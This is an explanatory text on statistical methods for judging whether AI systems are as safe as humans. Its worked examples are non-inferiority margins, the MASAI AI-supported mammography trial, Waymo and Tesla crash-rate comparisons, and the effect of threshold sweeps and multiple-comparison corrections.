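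Harm can also accumulate over a chain of studies. Suppose drug A is clearly better than a placebo, drug B is non-inferior to A, and drug C is non-inferior to B. Each step may lose a little effectiveness, so C could be much worse than A and, with generous margins, even worse than the placebo. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep". AI systems are especially exposed to it because developers update them often. If a developer tests each version only against the last one, with a 20% margin, and the true harm rate rises 15% with each update, every update could pass a well-run study, but the harm rate would double after five updates (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Testing each version against the original human comparator, with the same margin each time, would prevent this.

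Finally, researchers can choose the margin to fit the data. Any study can pass if the margin is wide enough, so an analyst who has seen an upper limit of 0.45 points can set the margin at 0.5 and claim non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact. It also objects to picking a margin in advance merely because the planned study could achieve it. With 500 patients per group and a harm rate of 6%, a study would need a margin of about 4.2 points to have an 80% chance of passing, which would allow the system to harm up to about 10% of patients. In such a situation, the agency advises researchers to admit that the study can't answer the question.

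The same problem arises when researchers fail to show superiority and then present the study as a non-inferiority study. FDA does not accept this if they had not fixed the margin before seeing the results. Testing for superiority after showing non-inferiority is much less suspect, because researchers check whether the same interval also excludes zero, a threshold they cannot change to suit the data. For a single outcome, FDA requires no statistical adjustment for this second test. Under the European draft, researchers should plan it in advance and include it in any correction for testing several outcomes.

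### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used a non-inferiority margin. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme to one of two ways of reading their scans.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. The software therefore influenced how much attention each scan received, but radiologists decided which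 women to call back for further tests.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, and explained it by the trade-off between these cancers and the radiologists' workload. The margin allows some harm in return for less work for radiologists, but Lång and colleagues do not say why they chose 20% rather than 10% or 30%.

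The 20% margin allows a rise of more than 20% in overlooked cancers, because many interval cancers are not mistakes. Some grow after the screening, and Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. If AI affected only those cancers, the number that radiologists overlooked could rise by 67–100% before the total number of interval cancers rose by 20%.

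The researchers also ran a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined. They would consider halting the trial if screening with AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. It found 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, and they concluded that using AI was safe. Staying above that limit is weak evidence of safety, since detection could have fallen by about two in five without reaching it. The ratio of the detection rates, 1.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5, is much better evidence that detection had not fallen.

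Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results for the main outcome in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
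| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The upper end of the ratio's confidence interval is 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show superiority, and the p-value for a difference was 0.41. If we treat the control group's rate as fixed, the data are compatible with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

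The AI group passed narrowly. The rates imply about 175 interval cancers in total, but by the formula above, a trial needs roughly 945 to have a good chance of ruling out a 20% increase if the two methods are equally safe. With only 175, the AI group had to have about 11% fewer interval cancers than the control group to pass, and it had 12% fewer. If the methods were equally safe, a trial with this many cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. The small number of cancers doesn't invalidate the finding, because the risk of wrongly passing a method that is 20% worse was only 2.5%. But a similar trial could easily fail without contradicting this one.

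Some accounts of the trial overstated its results. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), an announcement from the company behind Transpara, credited the software with contributing to a 12% reduction in interval cancers. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The AI group did have 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as non-significant. The company also highlighted a 27% reduction in aggressive interval cancers, based on 43 cases compared with 59. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, and Gommers and colleagues report the figure only descriptively.

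The trial supports the claim that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers. But sensitivity is an indirect measure of benefit, because it can rise without any fall in interval cancers. According to the expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, those extra detections would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. However, the panel notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for the earliest kind, for which overtreatment is the greater worry.

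The trial also gives good evidence that AI did not cause many more false alarms. With so many women in each group, the interval for the difference in specificity extends only about 0.15 percentage points either way. The p-value of 0.88 would not be enough evidence by itself. AI also reduced the workload, with 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

MASAI compared two radiologists reading scans without AI to one or two radiologists reading them with it. It therefore did not test whether AI is safer than radiologists, or examine letting the software clear low-risk scans on its own. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI system, one type of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists.

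## Comparing rates of rare harm, with driverless cars as the case

Because driverless cars and human drivers cover different miles, analysts compare their crashes per mile driven. Serious crashes are rare even in a million miles, so the result can depend on a few crashes.

### From a count to an interval

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It suits events that have a great many chances to happen, each with a tiny probability, as long as one event doesn't make another more likely. If a fleet's true rate is λ crashes per million miles and it drives m million miles, the expected number of crashes is μ = λm, and

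probability of exactly k crashes = e<sup>−μ</sup> μ<sup>k</sup> / k!

A fleet expected to have four crashes will have one or none about 9% of the time, and eight or more about 5% of the time. The standard deviation of the count is √μ, where μ is the expected count, so the relative uncertainty shrinks as the count grows. Two standard deviations are about 20% of a rate based on 100 crashes, and about 100% of a rate based on four.

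These percentages are too rough for small counts, so analysts use an exact interval. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% probability. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo's own researchers, calculate both ends from the gamma distribution:

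lower end = G(0.025; n) / m  
upper end = G(0.975; n + 1) / m

Here n is the number of crashes, and G(q; a) is the value that a gamma variable with shape a and scale 1 falls below with probability q.

In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50.0 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The formula gives limits of 49.3 and 81.7 crashes, so the interval for the rate runs from 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so the interval for Waymo's 68% reduction runs from 60% to 76%. The interval in *Rise of the machines* is almost the same.

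The simple model assumes a constant rate, but each software release can change the risk abruptly, as Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The interval is still valid for the fleet's average rate over the miles it drove, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, even when their rates differ. A shared fault is a bigger problem because if one software error makes many cars misjudge the same kind of junction, their crashes will cluster and the interval will be too narrow.

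### Comparing two counts

The human rate is also a count divided by miles. To test whether two rates differ, analysts can treat the total number of crashes as fixed and look at how the crashes split between the fleets. If both fleets have the same rate, the probability that a given crash involves a particular fleet equals that fleet's share of the total miles.

Suppose a driverless fleet has 4 crashes in 10 million miles and a human fleet has 36 in 30 million. The driverless fleet drove a quarter of the total miles, so if the crash rates were equal, we would expect it to have about 10 of the 40 crashes. The conditional binomial test takes the binomial probability of 4 or fewer, which is 1.6%, and doubles it, as in the exact McNemar test, to give a p-value of 0.032.

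The same method gives an interval for the ratio of the rates. The exact binomial interval for 4 out of 40 runs from 2.8% to 23.7%. If p is the driverless fleet's share of the crashes, t its miles and s the human fleet's miles, then

rate ratio = p / (1 − p) × s / t

The driverless fleet's rate is thus a third of the human rate, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.93 times the human rate. Waymo uses this method to calculate the reductions it publishes.

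People sometimes object that Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. That matters much less than it seems. With Y crashes in one fleet and X in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about

√(1/Y + 1/X)

In the IIHS analysis, Y is 64 and X is 901,525. The human crashes contribute less than a hundredth of one percent of the variance, so counting ten times as many would not noticeably narrow the interval. Waymo makes the same point with an earlier comparison based on 34 of its airbag crashes, in which adding billions of human miles made almost no difference once there were more than 100 million. Only more Waymo crashes can make the ratio more precise, and halving the interval takes four times as many. A very safe fleet therefore has to drive further than a dangerous one before anyone can measure its crash rate as precisely.

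### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known.

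| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Three crashes are enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries because the expected number was so much higher, but they are too few to measure Waymo's own rate well. The data are compatible with a true rate almost three times the observed one. A fourth such crash would raise the observed rate by a third but lower the reduction only from 95% to 93%.

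Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the crash list, mileage and human benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

### Deaths and the rule of three

If a fleet has driven m miles without a death, its estimated death rate is zero, but its true rate, λ deaths per mile, may be higher. The probability of no deaths is e<sup>−λm</sup>, which falls to 5% when λm is 3.0. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the rate is therefore about 3/m, a result known as the rule of three.

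Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and, at the human rate, 8.8 billion miles.

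In 2016 these distances seemed too long for road testing to provide proof. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the shorter one, 275 million miles. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies in a crash involving the cars, including crashes that other drivers cause. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

The national average is also the wrong benchmark for taxis on city streets. In the areas that IIHS studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes, while RAND's counts deaths.) Waymo had none in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. At the human rate, a fleet would average only 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so it would have none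 about a third of the time.

Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes. Waymo counts about three crashes in its category of serious injury or death, so at most about three of those were fatal. Its fatal crash rate would be significantly below the human rate if none or one was fatal, but not if two or three were. Waymo leaves crashes out of this category until it has the police report, so the count could rise. Waymo has not yet compared deaths separately, but it has published the human benchmarks and plans to run the comparison when a power calculation indicates that a difference would be detectable. Setting the benchmarks and timing in advance is good practice because it stops the company from choosing a definition or moment that flatters its results. The lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower rate of deaths likely, but Waymo has not yet demonstrated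 one.

### The IIHS study

Crash records for driverless cars include many minor crashes that the records for human drivers leave out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report almost any contact that caused damage, however slight. Human drivers usually report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then.

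To make the two comparable, *Rise of the machines* reviewed the companies' descriptions of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024. It reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, it assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%), and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

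The intervals in this table use the same method as before.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it provides almost no evidence about safety there. Since then, Waymo's mileage in the city has grown from 0.6 million to 21 million, and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

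The study's result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged that a person would have reported. Of the 64 crashes, they were confident about 25 and unsure about the other 39. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents among the 736 would make it 83% higher. Both figures are far outside the statistical interval of 60% to 76% fewer crashes, which assumes the classification is correct.

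Some evidence suggests that the classification was sensible. Police involvement appeared in the records of 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar standard to a comparable set of incidents. It classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower than the human one. Both methods rely on the companies' own descriptions, which Jang found often omit relevant facts. The model classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided that error by counting every recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

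The study is also not fully independent of Waymo, because it uses the company's own mileage figures. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors.

### Why bias can exceed sampling error

A confidence interval allows for luck in Waymo's crash record but not for a poorly matched human rate, which more miles won't correct. The table shows how much Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes (confidence interval 79% to 85%) would change under different choices.

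| Calculation | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| As published | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Human crashes counted once, not once per vehicle (a mistake) | 68% |
| Half of Waymo's miles empty and nobody ever hurt on them | 64% per occupied mile |

**Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the reported human rate by about 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The 32% comes from police data, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo says it has no straightforward way to calculate a confidence interval for this estimate, so the published interval treats it as exact. Waymo also acknowledges that reporting may differ from place to place. If the true share of unreported crashes were 20%, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 79%, and if it were 45%, the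 reduction would be 86%. Even if people reported every injury crash, Waymo would still have 74% fewer than human drivers.

The correction mattered more when the data were sparse. In Kusano and colleagues' study of the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo had two injury crashes in Phoenix. With the correction, its rate was 0.21 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.84), a significant difference. Without the correction, the ratio was 0.30 (0.03 to 1.23), and the difference was not significant.

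For minor crashes, the reporting gap can reverse the result. Kusano and colleagues describe an analysis by Cummings (2024) that found Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate. It compared every contact that Waymo had to report with the crashes that people reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues correctly object that this counts scrapes for Waymo but not for human drivers. They tried to make a fairer comparison, but the result depended on the source of the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for crashes with any damage was 57% higher than an estimate based on police reports, though not significantly so. It was 70% lower than a rate from ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors, which also recorded events without damage, such as hitting a kerb. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the question can't be settled for minor crashes with the available data, and Waymo now emphasises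 crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles, the mistake described earlier, would nearly halve the calculated human rate and give a reduction of 68%.

Waymo and IIHS both leave freeways out of the human figures because the driverless service hardly used them. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made people look safer. Other differences are harder to remove, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour and street in enough detail to adjust for them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests its cars spent more time on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If its cars drive more at night, when crash rates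 are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

Within a city, dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most. IIHS used whole urban areas, so its human rate for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. The choice of area has a very large effect on the human rate for injury crashes.

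| San Francisco comparator | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| IIHS: whole urban area, reported crashes | 1.28 |
| Kusano and colleagues: the county, reported crashes | 3.98 |
| Kusano and colleagues: the county, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| Waymo (2026): corrected and weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 |

The years and vehicle types also differ somewhat, but most of the fivefold gap comes from the area and the correction. This may explain why Waymo's results looked so much worse in San Francisco than in Phoenix in the IIHS study. Human drivers had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles across the San Francisco urban area, but 5.86 in the county alone, according to Kusano and colleagues. Waymo's 25 crashes would be about 73% fewer than expected at the county rate, instead of 35%. The IIHS researchers consider the wider area a reasonable comparison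 because people drive throughout it, but the county seems a better match for a taxi service confined to the city.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so fewer of its crashes count as injury crashes. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses data from several companies to compare driverless and human crashes above a minimum severity. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes in which the driverless car was occupied. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

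Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its better argument is that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Even in the table's extreme case, where half of the miles were driven with nobody in the car and nobody was hurt on those miles, Waymo's injury crash rate per occupied mile would still be 64% below the human rate. If the correction for unreported crashes were also removed, it would be 47% below.

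Another objection is that a rate per mile hides the miles a robotaxi drives empty, and a single passenger's trip may require several of them. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. At 18% of the human rate, each Waymo mile reduces injury crashes if it replaces more than 0.18 of a human-driven mile. If it replaces less, perhaps because the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, it increases them. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that its service could increase the total number of crashes only by raising overall traffic by more than 80%.

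The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, criticises both the claim that Waymo is "10x safer" and the conflicts of interest in the research, according to the notes to its podcast *Tesla's safety claims under scrutiny* (2026). Ten times safer would mean 90% fewer crashes. Waymo's own figures correspond to being about 6 times safer for injury crashes and 19 times safer for serious ones, and the IIHS figure to about 3 times safer for all reportable crashes, so no single multiple describes the evidence. Waymo's employees did write much of the research, which is a conflict of interest. But IIHS used a different method and a different human comparator, did not correct for unreported crashes, and still found a large reduction. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, several strong biases would all have to favour Waymo to produce that result.

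### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash record therefore reflects the software and the driver together. Even a perfectly matched comparison could show only that people are safer with FSD than without it, not that the software alone is safer than people.

Tesla makes much bolder claims. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) reported in November that the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla has also used figures of seven and ten.

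Tesla says it calculates the human crash rate from the number of vehicles in a federal survey of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and the miles driven by all vehicles in the country. It considers these crashes the closest federal match to its own "major collisions". The survey doesn't separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla splits the national rate using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. It also uses its own fleet to estimate the national rate of minor collisions. Those parts of the "U.S. average" therefore partly reflect Tesla drivers.

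Ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). They objected that Tesla counts FSD crashes only if an airbag deployed, while the national figure includes much milder ones, such as a crash that breaks a wheel and requires a tow. Counting only airbag crashes on both sides reduces the advantage from tenfold to threefold, according to heise's *Tesla FSD*. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car is 12.8, so newer safety equipment probably explains part of the remaining advantage.

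Tesla replies that its best evidence is a comparison with manually driven Teslas. This addresses differences in the age of the cars and the definition of a crash. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies for European regulators, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges in the document that the fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day and are not causal estimates.

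That choice could produce a large difference in crash rates by itself. Suppose cars crash once per million miles in easy conditions and four times in difficult ones, whether or not FSD is on. If drivers use FSD for miles that are 90% easy, and drive manually for miles that are 50% easy, the rates will be 1.3 per million miles with FSD and 2.5 without it. FSD will appear to prevent 48% of crashes although it prevents none. Tesla nonetheless calls the benefit "clear and undeniable" in its public explanation.

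A driver may also take over just before a crash, so an analyst has to decide how long after the takeover a crash still counts against the software. Tesla uses five seconds, and the federal reporting order uses thirty. In June 2026 Senator Markey and other lawmakers asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's shorter window and whether it had independently checked the company's safety claims. In *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, Stan (2026) reported that Tesla had presented the disputed figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

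Poor matching can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by the company's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and described the robotaxis as several times more dangerous than human drivers. The exact interval runs from 10 to 29 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 3.5 police-reported crashes per million that IIHS found in Austin. But the 14 crashes came from the same kind of company reports that IIHS had to filter. If a person would have reported only 22% of them, as in the IIHS data, about three would remain. That is a rate of about 4 per million miles, with an interval from roughly 1 to 11. The true share may be higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, just as the service was starting.

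## Threshold sweeps and multiple comparisons

Suppose the tool in the running example gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it made its 45 unsafe decisions at a threshold of 10. The same scores would have led to different decisions at a threshold of 5 or 20. A developer can try dozens of thresholds in seconds, compare the tool's decisions at each one with the clinicians', and publish the best result. This is called a threshold sweep, and it can make a tool look safer than it is.

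### How a threshold trades one error for another

Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous cases but causes more false alarms. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives an example from prostate cancer, where doctors can use PSA density to decide who needs a biopsy. A cutoff of 0.08 flags 98% of men with the disease but clears only 16% of men without it. A cutoff of 0.05 flags 99.6% and clears 3%. For 1,000 men with cancer and 1,000 without, the lower cutoff results in 16 fewer missed cancers and 130 more unnecessary biopsies.

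A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. The vertical axis is sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Strict thresholds are at the bottom left of the curve and lenient ones at the top right. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a better system has a higher curve.

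A doctor who only decides whether to recall a patient has one sensitivity and one false alarm rate, and so appears as a point. If the point is below the system's curve, at some threshold the system catches more dangerous cases with the same number of false alarms.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 British mammogram readers. It tested the system at the developer's threshold of 10 and at 4.5, where the system's false alarm rate matched the readers' average.

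| | Average reader | AI, threshold 10 | AI, threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers located and recalled | 83.2% | 87.5% (p = 0.12) | 90.9% (p < 0.01) |
| Cancer-free breasts cleared | 79.2% | 87.4% (p < 0.001) | Matched to readers |

At the developer's threshold, the system's demonstrated advantage was fewer false alarms. At the lower one, it was finding more cancers.

The choice of threshold can also determine whether a system looks worse than people or about the same. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screenings. When the researchers matched the AI system's sensitivity to that of the first radiologist to read each scan, its specificity was slightly but significantly lower (97.5% against 97.7%). When they matched its specificity instead, the AI and the radiologist were comparable on every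 measure of accuracy.

Averaging people into one point can make them look worse than they are. Suppose one reader catches 60% of cancers with a 5% false alarm rate, another catches 94% with a 35% rate, and both points are on a system's curve. On average, they catch 77% of cancers with a 20% false alarm rate. On a curve of a standard shape, the system would catch about 86% at that rate, so it would seem 9 percentage points better than the average reader even though it is no better than either of them.

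### Some threshold, a fixed threshold, and both errors

A claim that a system is safer than clinicians at some threshold means little. Any tool can miss fewer emergencies than clinicians if its threshold is low enough, because at the extreme it sends everybody to the emergency department. Lowering the threshold doesn't guarantee a better result on a score that also counts unnecessary referrals, but someone who tries many thresholds may still find one where the tool scores better by chance.

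A claim about a threshold fixed in advance is stronger because the researchers could not have searched for the threshold that gave the best result. But the tool may still have reduced false negatives by increasing false positives, or the reverse, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is.

An even stronger claim is that the system is no worse on either type of error and better on at least one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) defines an acceptable software update this way, as one that is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one.

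Kelly, Wilson and colleagues met this standard with a Google system in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). They set its thresholds on separate, earlier data, then tested it on 115,973 British screenings. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the study counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the readers, a difference well within the margin of 5 percentage points.

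Even in this result, the system found about 208 more cancers but raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. The margin would have allowed false alarms to rise from 4.8% to 9.8% of women without cancer.

*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* falls short of the standard. The AI system it describes had much higher specificity than radiologists (93.0% against 77.6%), and its sensitivity was "not significantly different" (67.1% against 69.9%, p = 0.516). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the system's sensitivity of about 11 percentage points below the radiologists' to 6 points above, so the system may well miss more cancers than they do.

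### What searching does

If a tool is exactly as safe as clinicians, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it safer. The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one such false positive in a set of tests. For N independent tests, each with a false positive rate of δ, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula

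familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>N</sup>

If an AI tool is exactly as safe as the clinicians, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests at the 2.5% level will wrongly show it to be safer is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or 40%. With 100 tests, the chance is 92%. These chances are lower if the tool is less safe than the clinicians.

Tests of different thresholds on the same cases are correlated. Moving a threshold from 20 to 21 changes the decision only for patients whose scores lie between the two, so the second test largely repeats the first. The familywise error rate for 20 thresholds is therefore between 2.5% and 40%, depending on how far apart the thresholds are.

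Westphal and Zapf (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, simulated ten diagnostic tests on the same patients. To pass, each test had to exceed a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. In the worst case, with no correction, the familywise error rate was 20% or more instead of the intended 2.5%. In more realistic simulations, it was below 0.5% at nearly all sample sizes. One reason is that a test that falls short on both measures passes only if chance raises both estimates enough. Searching across many tests or thresholds is therefore most likely to produce a false claim when the claim depends on only one type of error or on a single combined score.

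The best result in a search also tends to exaggerate the advantage, because it is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a hospital tests 20 tools, each on its own 1,000 cases, and all are exactly as safe as the clinicians. If each result has a standard error of 0.80 percentage points, as in the running example, the best tool will on average look about 1.5 points safer than the clinicians, which is as large as the advantage in that example.

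Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this exaggeration with real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and drew thousands of simulated studies from the pool. In each one, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people and 1.8 points in studies of 1,000. A cutoff fixed beforehand did not produce this bias. Real studies of depression questionnaires have a median of 194 participants, only about 20 of whom have depression.

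### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, as Kelly and colleagues did. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the final test needs no correction. But this takes more data. If the hospital in the running example used half its 1,000 cases to choose a threshold, the interval from the other half would be about 40% wider than one from all 1,000. The hospital could instead test several thresholds on all the cases and correct for their number.

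The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to be significant at 0.125% instead of 2.5%. The correction works even when the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 20 tests, a study would need about 90% more cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at a given threshold.

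Holm's method gives the same protection and always finds at least as many differences. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. In this invented example, the tool has a lower harm rate than the clinicians at all four thresholds.

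| Threshold | p-value | Limit under Holm | Passes uncorrected | Passes Bonferroni (0.0125) | Passes Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 15 | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | 0.045 | Not reached | Yes | No | No |

The threshold of 20 fails although its p-value is below 0.05, because Holm's method stops at the first failure. Researchers often report the result as adjusted p-values (here 0.016, 0.042, 0.060 and 0.060) and compare them with the usual 0.05.

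The method is valid because a false positive requires a low p-value to arise by chance at a threshold where there is no real difference. If there are three such thresholds, at most one test can come before the first of them in the order, so the p-value for that first one must be below 0.05 / 3 to count as significant. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

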